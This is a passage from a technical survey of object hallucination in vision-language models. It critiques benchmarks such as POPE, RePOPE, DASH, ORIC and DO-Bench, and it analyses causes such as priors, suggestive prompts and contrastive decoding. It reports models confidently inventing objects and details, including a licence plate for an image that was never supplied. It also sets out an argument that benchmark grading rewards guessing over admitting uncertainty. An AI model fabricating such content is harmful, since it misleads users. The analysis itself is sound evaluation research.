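MultiModal-GPT's scores show a weakness in F1. A model that says yes to all 3,000 questions is right 1,500 times, so its accuracy and precision are both 50%. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 67%. A model that answers at random, half yes and half no, gets an F1 of 50%, and one that always says no gets 0. A model that ignores the image can therefore raise its F1 by saying yes more often, even though false yes answers are the error that POPE is supposed to detect.

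A model that never says yes to an absent object but misses half of the present ones has 100% precision and 50% recall. Its F1 is 67%, the same as that of the model that says yes to every object it is asked about, although its accuracy is 75% rather than 50%. An F1 score on POPE therefore means little without the share of yes answers.

The same weakness affects the evidence that POPE is stable. Li, Du and colleagues put the questions to LLaVA in four wordings and found that its F1 varied far less than its CHAIR score. But LLaVA said yes to over 95% of the questions in the standard wording, and any model that does this gets an F1 close to 67%. The small variation in F1 may therefore reflect LLaVA's tendency to say yes more than the stability of POPE.

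Accuracy counts both inventions and omissions as errors, so it can rise even when a model invents more objects. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method called CORAL that raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on random questions from 83.3% to 90.3%. Recall rose from 72.8% to 89.8%, while precision fell from 92.1% to 90.8%, which implies that the model said yes to 6.2% of the absent objects before and 9.1% after. For a second model, Qwen-VL, the rate of false yes answers stayed at about 3%. For both models, the whole gain on these questions came from better recognition of objects that were there.

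### Wrong labels in COCO

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO, whose annotators made mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel every question by consensus. Of POPE's "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of its "no" answers. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli, and they had missed people behind glass. The ambiguous cases included teddy bears labelled as bears.

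Neuhaus and Hein then scored 17 open models against the old and the corrected labels, leaving out the ambiguous questions. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model answered yes more often (54%, against 44%), so it had gained more from questions wrongly labeled "yes". On random questions, the number of false yes answers nearly doubled for most models, because POPE had counted many of them as correct.

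Errors in the other direction, where an object labelled absent is actually in the picture, make models look worse than they are. The small open model PaliGemma answered yes to 137 of the 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked those pictures for *DASH* and found the object in 35, but could not decide about 31 others. That leaves 71 clear hallucinations, or 1.6% of the questions.

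A person who made no mistakes would score below 100% on POPE, because some of its labels are wrong. If every ambiguous label matched their judgement, they would agree with 90.7% of the yes labels and 98.3% of the no labels, for an accuracy of 94.5%. If half of the ambiguous labels went against them, they would score about 90%. Good models are already close to this. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *ORIC* that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 88.6 on POPE, while LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an open model more than a year and a half older, scored 88.1. POPE can still identify a model that gives the same answer to every question, but it no longer separates good models from each other. Correcting the labels helps with the ranking, but Neuhaus and Hein say it does little to stop models from scoring near the maximum, since many get over 90% of both the yes and the no questions right.

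### Searching the web for pictures that fool a model

A model can do well on COCO's everyday scenes and still make consistent mistakes elsewhere. DASH automatically searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that cause such mistakes. It covers 380 kinds of object.

The search for one object, say a leopard, begins with a language model that writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a model think of leopards but contain none. One version of DASH uses these texts directly as search queries. The other feeds them to an image generator and adjusts the generator's input to reduce

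*L* = −log *p*_model("Yes") − log(1 − *p*_detector(leopard)).

The first term is small when the tested model is likely to report a leopard. The second is small when a separate object detector finds none, which keeps the generator from drawing one. The resulting artificial picture leads the tested model to report a leopard that is not there, and DASH uses it only to search for similar real pictures.

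For each query, DASH retrieves 20 real images. It discards any in which the detector's confidence that the object is present is above a low threshold of 0.1, and keeps the remaining images in which the model wrongly reports the object. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones, checks them in the same way and groups those that pass into clusters. A cluster shows that a mistake is systematic, because many similar images trigger it.

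Across three models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. Some of the mistakes make sense, such as PaliGemma reporting ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others are harder to explain, such as an apple in pictures of colourful rubber boots, a sausage in pictures of baobab trees and leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the model had learned of "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, although the beads in these pictures were not spotted. They checked ten images for each object by hand and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the finds are real errors.

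They also built a small benchmark, DASH-B, from pictures that two further models had got wrong too. It covers 70 objects, with 1,341 hand-checked pictures that lack the object being asked about and as many pictures that contain it. PaliGemma 2 3B correctly rejected 97% of the absent objects on POPE but only 41% on DASH-B. Ovis2-8B, one of the best open models on POPE, fell from 95% to 45%. GPT-4o-mini did best on DASH-B but still reported 23% of the absent objects as present.

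These rates don't estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes a picture without the object only if it fooled several models. The models are also old by now. DASH does show that a model can score well on POPE and still make thousands of repeatable mistakes. Training PaliGemma on some of the pictures raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%, while its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%. A developer who looked only at POPE would have concluded that the training made the model slightly worse.

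### Objects that clash with their scene

ORIC also uses COCO's photographs but makes the questions harder. Li, Ling and colleagues began with 50 POPE questions, half with the answer "yes". For each one, they kept the photograph and the correct answer but changed the object. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", since a vehicle was also in the picture. For a rural scene with a cow, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?". Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones.

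These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for yes answers and the F1 for no answers. A model that always gives the same answer gets (67 + 0)/2 = 33, so macro F1 avoids the main fault of POPE's F1.

The full benchmark automates the swap for 1,000 photographs and 2,000 questions. For questions with the answer "yes", GPT-5 receives only the names of the larger objects in a photograph and guesses whether a certain smaller object is there too. The benchmark uses the objects that GPT-5 wrongly guessed were absent. For questions with the answer "no", the program finds a similar-looking photograph and picks the absent objects that best match it according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

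Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored highest at 79.6, just ahead of GPT-5 at 78.6. Most models omitted more objects than they invented. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, missed 25% of the present objects and said yes to 15% of the absent ones. To isolate the effect of plausibility, Li, Ling and colleagues compared plausible absent objects with randomly chosen ones on the same type of photograph. GPT-5 said yes to about 4% of the random objects and 16% of the plausible ones.

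ORIC's objects are smaller on average than POPE's, which might explain some of the omissions. But GPT-5's recall also fell for large objects, from 94% on POPE to 84% on ORIC, so size can't explain all of them. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since COCO's annotators are most likely to have overlooked an object where it would be expected. But a check of 300 questions found six faulty ones, and when people relabelled 200 questions from scratch, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6 against their answers, almost the same as before, so most of its errors seem to be real.

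### Several images at once

In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on 3,484 questions about sets of images, such as "Is there at least one zebra in any of these images?" and "In which image are exactly three zebras present?" The benchmark, MIOH, covers the existence, number, appearance and position of objects. The models averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%.

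The overall error rate of more than a third overstates how often these two models hallucinate, because it also counts misperceptions, such as miscounting zebras, and cases where a model picks the wrong image for an object that does exist. On the questions about existence alone, GPT-5 scored 78.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.4%, though even these include questions such as which object appears in all the images. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

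GPT-5's accuracy on the existence questions depended on what made them difficult. It got about 91% of the easy ones right. Accuracy fell only to 89% when the scene suggested an absent object, but to 78% when objects were small or half-hidden, and to 55% when there were more images.

The drop isn't fully explained by the extra chances for a mistake that come with more images. Min and colleagues repeated some of the questions, asking about one image at a time and combining the answers. Every model in the comparison did better this way, even though one would expect errors to build up across the answers, as they do over a long caption. The models apparently recognise the objects but lose track of them among several pictures. A user who needs to know whether any of a set of photographs shows a certain object will probably get a more reliable answer by asking about each one separately.

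### Questions that take the object for granted

The question "What colour is the dog's collar?" presupposes a dog, so it doesn't invite the answer "no" as "Is there a dog?" does. If the picture contains no dog, a grounded answer has to reject the premise, which means the model must check for the dog without being asked. The French question about the black sheep was of this kind.

*HaloQuest* (2024) distinguishes two problems with questions such as "What colour is the dog's collar?" The question has a false premise if it contradicts the picture, for example because there is no dog. It has insufficient context if the picture can't settle it, for example because the dog's fur hides the collar. The right answers are "there is no dog" and "I can't see the collar", and a model that names a colour in either case has invented it.

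*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) compares direct questions about whether an object is present with questions that presuppose it. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that there was no person in a picture of a car park, but when asked to describe where the person was, it placed one "near the yellow car". The paper's benchmark, HALLUCINOGEN, uses three kinds of presupposing question, about where an object is, what surrounds it and what would happen if it were removed. In a picture of a child eating at a table, a model located a non-existent toy car "just behind the glass". When asked what would change without the car, it replied that the car added "an interesting and unexpected element to the scene".

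Seth and colleagues tested eleven models, all now old, and report that most performed close to random guessing on most of these questions. If half of the objects are present, a model that never checks and accepts every premise will also score 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step made them hallucinate more.

Scoring is harder here than for yes-or-no questions. HALLUCINOGEN's program counts an answer as a denial if it contains a word such as "no" or "not", which would misclassify "the car is not far from the child". Seth and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge and found that the two methods generally agreed. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a newer test of hallucinations caused by a question's premise, uses a model judge throughout. People who graded 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it 95.5% of the time. Judging whether an answer accepts a premise seems much easier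 for models than finding a subtle error in a long caption.

### Direct answers and free descriptions

A model's answers to direct questions do not reliably predict what it will write in a description. Li, Du and colleagues did find close agreement between answers and captions for two models. InstructBLIP answered no when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. But InstructBLIP's captions in that study averaged about eight words, and captions that short leave out nearly every object, regardless of how the model would answer a question about it. The result is therefore weak evidence about captions of 200 words.

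The other models in the same study show that a model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. MultiModal-GPT said yes to practically every object it was asked about, but only 15% of its short captions contained an invented object. A model that tends to agree will confirm any object a question names, but it can limit its captions to the most obvious objects. A poor score on POPE may therefore reflect a bias toward answering yes more than a failure to recognize what is in the image.

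The opposite case, in which a model passes the direct test but still invents objects in descriptions, matters more in practice. This can happen partly because far more kinds of object are absent from a photograph than present. Suppose a photograph contains 5 of COCO's 80 kinds of object, and a model says yes to all 5 and to 2% of the absent kinds. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 99%. But with 75 absent kinds, it would say yes to 1.5 of them on average, so 23% of the 6.5 objects it confirmed would not be there. POPE asks about only three absent objects per photograph, while a description can include any absent object the model would wrongly confirm.

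LLaVA-1.5 may be better at rejecting absent objects in yes/no questions than at leaving them out of captions. Its POPE results imply that it wrongly answers yes to about 6% of questions about randomly chosen absent objects, whereas Hsu and colleagues found that 28% of the objects it described as present in its captions were absent. The two studies used different pictures and labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

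A description also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Models invent more in the later parts of a caption, while a yes-or-no question is usually asked on its own and concerns a single object. Descriptions include colours, counts and actions as well, which questions about whether an object is present don't test.

Finally, a model can learn the question format without becoming more accurate in general. PaliGemma's developers had trained it on questions of the form "Is [object] in the image?" Augustin and colleagues tested it with eleven wordings of the question on pictures that DASH had found for the three models. It gave a false yes 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with a wording close to its training. The pictures were the same, so the better result with the familiar wording may not carry over to another question, let alone to a description.

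## Why expectation overrides what the image shows

Models report plausible absent objects more often than implausible ones, which suggests that their expectations affect what they report. These expectations are usually called priors, meaning what a model has learned in training to treat as likely before it takes the image into account. Priors help most of the time. A grey shape beside a keyboard is usually a mouse, and a model without priors would misread many blurred or half-hidden objects. Priors cause errors when they outweigh clear evidence in the image or lead the model to report something for which the image has no evidence.

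Suppose a model reports a fork beside a plate when there is no fork. It may have learned that forks accompany plates, the question may have hinted at a fork, or the picture may have been too blurred to tell. The mistake alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but changing the input can help. If the model stops reporting a fork when the plate is removed and everything else stays the same, the plate was part of the cause.

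### Objects that usually appear together

Photographs of skis usually include a person, so a model may learn to treat the person as evidence for skis. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such pairings affect models' answers. They used an image-editing model to replace an object in each of 757 COCO photographs with something that rarely appears in the same surroundings. An edited picture could show skis under a bear's paw, for example. They discarded poor edits by hand, which left 1,387 altered pictures.

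They then asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 about an object the edit had left alone, such as the skis, and about an absent object that often appears with the removed one. The edit doesn't change the correct answers, so a model that relied only on the pixels showing each object should do equally well before and after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

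| Model | Object still present: before | After | Absent object: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 | 85.6 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 | 86.1 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 | 68.2 | 97.6 | 98.1 |

Kimi-VL reported 24.8% of the absent objects when the picture contained the object they usually appear with, and 14.6% when that object was removed. InternVL2.5 also improved markedly, but the other seven models improved by less than three percentage points. All nine became worse at recognising the objects that were still in the picture.

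Some of this could happen simply because a model is more likely to answer "no" when a picture looks odd or badly edited. It would then miss more present objects and report fewer absent ones, regardless of what it had learned about which objects appear together. For Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5, "yes" answers fell much more for the absent companions than for the present objects, which points to the pairing itself. The other models' results don't separate the two explanations. An edit that swapped in an equally ordinary object would help distinguish them.

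Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of the unusual objects that Xu and colleagues inserted, which is one reason they also suggest that newer models may depend more on familiar pairings. But it missed 30% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs too, so it seems to be biased toward answering no in general. The experiment shows that surroundings affect answers, but the claim that this effect comes from training is still an inference, because the experiment changed the pictures and not the training data.

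### Text that suggests an answer

A prompt can also create an expectation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *DO-Bench* to separate the effect of a suggestion from that of weak perception. They generated 124 scenes, each with one object that doesn't belong there, and edited out one that does from each. For example, a scene might show a kitchen with a trumpet among the pans and no kettle.

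In the first part of the test, the image stays the same and only the text changes, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the text. The model first gets a neutral question about the trumpet. The next three versions put a false statement before the question: "I suspect there is no trumpet in the image", then the same statement with "I believe" and finally with "I am certain". For the kettle, which is not in the image, the false statement pushes the model towards answering yes.

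In the second part, the question stays neutral while the model sees the whole kitchen, then a crop with the trumpet and the things around it, and then the trumpet alone. If the model says there is no trumpet in the full scene but finds it in the crop, the problem was perception.

Each part has its own score:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (% missed in the wider crop + % missed in the tight crop)

PriorRobust = 100 − ½ (*E*_present + *E*_absent)

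Here *E* is the average error rate over the four levels of suggestion, computed as the area under the curve. With error rates *e*₀ to *e*₃, it is (*e*₀/2 + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃/2)/3. A model that misses the trumpet in 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of scenes as the suggestion gets stronger has an *E* of about 32%.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
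| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The newest models resist suggestion far better than the old open ones, while the two groups' perception scores differ less. But PerceptionAbility covers only objects that are present, so a model that always answers yes would score 100. This probably inflates InstructBLIP's score. PriorRobust includes the neutral question, so ordinary perception errors also lower that score.

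The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues combined every level of suggestion with every crop, using four sizes of InternVL2.5. Stronger suggestions led to more denials even when the object filled the picture, and closer crops led to fewer denials even under the strongest suggestion. For most of the models, cropping helped about equally at each level of suggestion, as one would expect if suggestion and weak perception are separate causes whose effects add up. A smaller test with 50 real photographs showed the same trends, so they don't depend on generated scenes.

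A model that accepts the false statement "I am certain there is no trumpet" may be deferring to the user rather than relying on what it learned in training. The yes-or-no format also rules out a sensible reply such as "I can see a trumpet, although you say there isn't one." DO-Bench therefore shows that text can override an image, but it is weaker evidence about the expectations a model has when nobody suggests anything.

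### Familiar facts against altered pictures

Counting the legs of a five-legged dog tests those expectations more directly, because the question can be neutral. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a stripe or circle to well-known logos. They also changed flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for animals' legs.

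The optical illusions raise the average. Their questions have yes-or-no answers, and the models scored 51% on them, about what guessing would give. On the other six tasks, the models averaged 11%.

The models gave the familiar fact, such as four legs for a dog, in 76% of all their answers. Their errors should be more scattered if they were simply bad at counting. Their perfect score on the original images doesn't show that they can count legs, since answering "four" from memory would also be correct. Answering "four" for the altered dog is therefore a misperception rather than an invention.

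Vo and colleagues then changed the conditions to see what triggered the familiar answer:

| Change | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Add the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| Tell the model to use only what is visible | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Ask the model to double-check | 17.1% | 19.8% |

Removing the background had the largest effect, and it also cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. But for animals it meant cropping the picture to the legs, which hides clues to what the animal is and makes the legs more prominent. The test therefore mixes the two factors that DO-Bench separates. Adding the name is a smaller but cleaner intervention, because the picture stays intact and the label doesn't make the legs or stripes harder to see.

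Training can make a large difference. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to count, got 74% of the leg questions right. Larger general models were not better than smaller ones, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter version (68% against 53%). GPT-5 got 31% right overall and 85% on chess pieces, but only 5% on legs.

An expectation can come from the image itself as well as from training. In one task, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the dots in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, so the expectation came from the other cells.

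### Detail lost in the image encoder

A model can't report what its language part never receives. An encoder that resizes every picture to 336 × 336 pixels shrinks a photograph 4,032 pixels wide to a twelfth of its width. A bird that was 120 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, smaller than one 14-pixel patch, and its legs are barely visible. To describe the bird, the language model would have to rely largely on what birds usually look like.

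The benefit of cropping in DO-Bench is consistent with this explanation, but also with the possibility that the encoder passes on the detail and the language model fails to pick it out of a crowded scene.

To find where the information disappears, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only vectors from inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier was 95% accurate with the encoder's vectors, 91% after the connecting network and 89% in the last layer of the language model. The full model was 50% accurate and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

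The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, where there is no fact to memorise, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time at every stage, while the full model scored 66%. Much of the gap therefore reflects the model's failure to use available information, whether or not it has a prior. The language model had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. An image editor had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs, though this can't explain the result for rectangles.

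Oh and Hwang (2026) reached a similar view of encoders in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, using a test that required matching pictures with accurate captions. Comparing the picture with each noun as well as with the whole caption raised accuracy by 39.6% without further training, so the information needed to reject many wrong captions must already have been available.

Encoders may still add errors of their own. Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, translated a model's internal vectors into the words they most resemble. In a skiing picture without a bag, some image vectors translated to "bag". The vectors for the words in the user's request, which had already absorbed information from the image, gave "bag" little support. Across several models, these request vectors separated real from invented objects better than the image vectors did, by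 at least 8 points of AUROC. This suggests that image vectors sometimes contain false evidence, not just too little detail. However, Lai and colleagues read these vectors inside the language model, so the false evidence may have arisen there rather than in the encoder.

### Reliance on the model's own earlier words

As a description grows, the model has more of its own text to continue. After "a table with plates, glasses and", the word "forks" is likely even if the picture has none. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, a study led from Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried to detect this from a model's attention weights. These are numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. They add up to 1, so

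*s*_start + *s*_image + *s*_request + *s*_own words = 1,

where *s*_start is the weight on a marker at the beginning of the sequence. The Prelim Attention Score is the last term, the total weight on the words the model has already written, averaged over the parallel attention units ("heads") in the first layer.

Three older models, each with 7 billion parameters, described thousands of photographs in detail. They were more likely to have invented the objects with high scores. The score identified invented objects with an average AUROC of 85.0, compared with 80.3 for the best earlier method, which uses attention to the image. The score takes little extra computation because the model already produces the weights.

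In a second test, which is closer to an intervention, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues kept the words the model had written so far, swapped in other pictures and measured how much the model's score for the next object changed. The score tended to change less for invented objects (an average AUROC of 82.2), so those words depended less on the picture. The test doesn't show which earlier words mattered, or whether the request or a general habit of the model was responsible instead.

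A low share of attention to the image seems to be weak evidence by itself that an object is invented. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, for both real and invented objects. Invented objects tend to come later, so they receive less attention on average, even though at most positions in the caption they receive as much as real objects or more.

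An example with made-up numbers shows how this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen. Suppose real objects get 0.30 of the attention early in a caption and 0.10 late, while invented objects get 0.32 early and 0.12 late. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Higher attention then seems to indicate that an object is real, although invented objects get slightly more attention at each position.

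Zohrabi and colleagues tested attention to the image rather than the Prelim Attention Score, but the same problem may well affect both. A word late in a caption has more earlier words to attend to and is also more likely to name an invented object. One of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own results suggests this. The marker at the start of the sequence carries no information about the scene, yet on COCO, first-layer attention to it detected invented objects almost as well as attention to the model's own words (83.5 against 84.8).

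*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) reproduces the laboratory's announcement, which quotes a researcher who believes the score can identify the moment a model starts to "over-rely on its own words". The score is a useful warning sign, but the experiments don't establish that it can do this. Showing that the earlier words cause the invention would require changing them and checking whether the invented object disappears. Direct changes to attention have also been hard to interpret because they can shorten the captions too, as the method that targeted LLaVA's attention heads did.

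### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which puts even more of their own text between the image and the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight small reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse on five tests of perception and hallucination. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone declined less than those first trained to imitate worked examples.

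This comparison doesn't isolate the length of the reasoning, because the additional training changed the models in other ways. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length within the same model. They limited the number of tokens, or added the word "Wait" when the model stopped so that it would continue. In a third method, they took the average difference *d* between the model's internal states during long and short reasoning and added a multiple of it to each state:

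*S*_new = *S* + α*d*, with α between −0.15 and 0.15.

A positive α makes the reasoning longer. In most cases, accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning grew, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning section empty made the models worse at both.

They attribute the decline to attention shifting from the image to the user's request as the reasoning gets longer. The evidence for this explanation is correlational and has the same weakness as other evidence from attention.

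Results on the altered pictures raise further doubt about the idea that long reasoning makes models fall back on what they expect. In Vo and colleagues' study, the reasoning models' accuracy rose to about 40% with more reasoning and then declined, but the share of familiar answers kept falling. At the longest lengths, the models were making different mistakes rather than returning to "four legs". The researchers observed these lengths rather than setting them, and a model may reason longer about harder pictures, so length may not have caused the decline. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, it was more accurate the longer it worked, perhaps because it could look at the image again at each step.

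Among newer models, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode had the best result on DO-Bench, so reasoning and good perception are clearly compatible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many visual problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, but that they still reason about geometry only about as well as young children. The very low scores on altered pictures come from 2025 models and are probably out of date, but progress on images seems to have been slower than in mathematics or programming.

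### Subtracting the prior

If a prior causes hallucinations, one might measure it and subtract it. That is the idea of visual contrastive decoding, which Leng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model processes the real image and a copy degraded with random noise. With the degraded copy it has little to go on, so its preferences should mostly reflect its priors. For each possible next word *y*, the method combines the two raw scores, which the model would normally turn into probabilities:

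score(*y*) = (1 + α) · *s*(*y* | real image) − α · *s*(*y* | degraded image),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a table has a cup on it but no fork, and α is 1:

| Next word | Score with real image | Score with degraded image | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 |
| fork | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2 × 3.2 − 3.0 = 3.4 |

If "fork" and "cup" were the only options, the model would choose "fork" with a probability of 55% before the subtraction. Degrading the image hardly changes the score for "fork", which suggests that the word came from the model's prior expectations. After the subtraction, "cup" has a probability of 83%.

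The method improved results on POPE, but Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that little of the improvement came from reducing hallucination. Given a degraded image, LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered no, presumably because no objects were recognisable. The method doubles the scores from the real image and subtracts those from the degraded one, which pushes answers towards yes. If "no" leads "yes" by 0.4 with the real image and by 2.0 with the degraded one, the combined lead is 2 × 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.2, and the answer becomes yes whether or not the object is there.

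Their results for LLaVA-1.5 include the share of questions the model answered yes. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions in each set, so readers can work out how many absent objects the model reported. GQA is a second collection of photographs.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2% |
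| COCO, random | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% | 8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23% |
| GQA, adversarial | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35% |

On COCO, accuracy rose while the rate of invented objects nearly quadrupled. The model had been answering no too often, so the additional yes answers corrected more missed objects than they added invented ones. On GQA, it was already answering yes too often, and accuracy fell. Yin and colleagues obtained similar gains by adding an instruction to answer yes if possible, which does not help the model perceive the image.

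Other reported gains come from a safeguard in the method, which avoids absurd words by discarding every word whose probability is less than a fraction β of the most likely word's. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If it picked its answer at random according to these probabilities, it would wrongly say yes 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 9.12%, so the safeguard discards "yes" and the model always says no. Always choosing the most likely answer has the same effect without any subtraction. Yin and colleagues found that the safeguard alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement over random selection.

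*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) also found no real benefit from contrastive decoding in free-text descriptions, which the method was meant for and which may be a fairer test than yes-or-no questions. The subtraction raised the scores of invented objects as often as it lowered them, and replacing it with random noise left benchmark results unchanged or improved them.

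A model's response to a degraded picture is a poor measure of its prior, because the response also reflects how the model behaves when it can't make out the image, so these failures don't show that priors are harmless.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The causes so far concern how a model arrives at a wrong answer. A further question is why it gives that answer instead of admitting that it can't tell. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation based on how developers grade models. For the text-only case, the argument runs as follows:

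1. A model that is unsure can either guess or say "I don't know".
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".
3. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero.
4. Developers train and choose models to do well on such benchmarks.
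5. They therefore end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

The third premise follows by arithmetic from the grading in the second. The fourth is an empirical claim about developers, and is the most open to dispute because they also train models on human preferences and test them for honesty. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty. A guess then has a positive expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

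Much of this carries over to questions about images. POPE and DO-Bench accept only yes or no, so they give no credit for "I can't tell". The incentive to guess may be even stronger than for text, because guesses based on priors are so often right. A model that said a dog had four legs without checking the image would almost always be correct. Benchmarks made from ordinary photographs reward this habit, and the errors it causes appear only in unusual pictures.

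The argument applies less well to the altered pictures. It explains wrong answers given with low confidence, but the models that miscounted these pictures seemed confident. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same questions five times. On average, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and rated their confidence at 91%, but were right only 18% of the time. A penalty for wrong answers would not deter a confident model from answering, unless training also taught it when its perception is unreliable.

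Incentives are also different for free descriptions. A model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less, whereas training for a high CIDEr score sometimes increased hallucination in Rohrbach and colleagues' tests. That result is the closest support for the incentive argument in image description, although CIDEr rewards familiar wording rather than guessing itself.

### What the interventions establish

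Interventions give the strongest evidence for the effect of suggestive text, because DO-Bench changes only the words and keeps the image the same. Cropping shows just as directly that poor visibility causes some denials, but not whether the encoder or the language model is responsible. Experiments also support an effect of familiar facts, since adding a subject's name to an altered picture made the answers worse. The evidence that the language model overrides a correct signal from the encoder comes from classifiers, which show that information is present but not how the model uses it. Interventions clearly support an effect of familiar object pairings in only two of nine models.

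Changing the length of reasoning affects accuracy in small models, but the evidence for the proposed mechanism, declining attention to the image, is only correlational. The evidence that invented objects come from a model's own earlier words is also correlational. The effect of grading on answers about images is mostly inferred from how benchmarks award points.

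## Describing images, files and results that were never supplied

When a model is given a photograph, its expectations compete with what the photograph shows. Testers can see what those expectations produce on their own by withholding the photograph. They send a question that only makes sense with an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without attaching one or mentioning that it is missing. A grounded reply has to point out that there is no image, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro replied that the plate was BYR 3342, from Texas.

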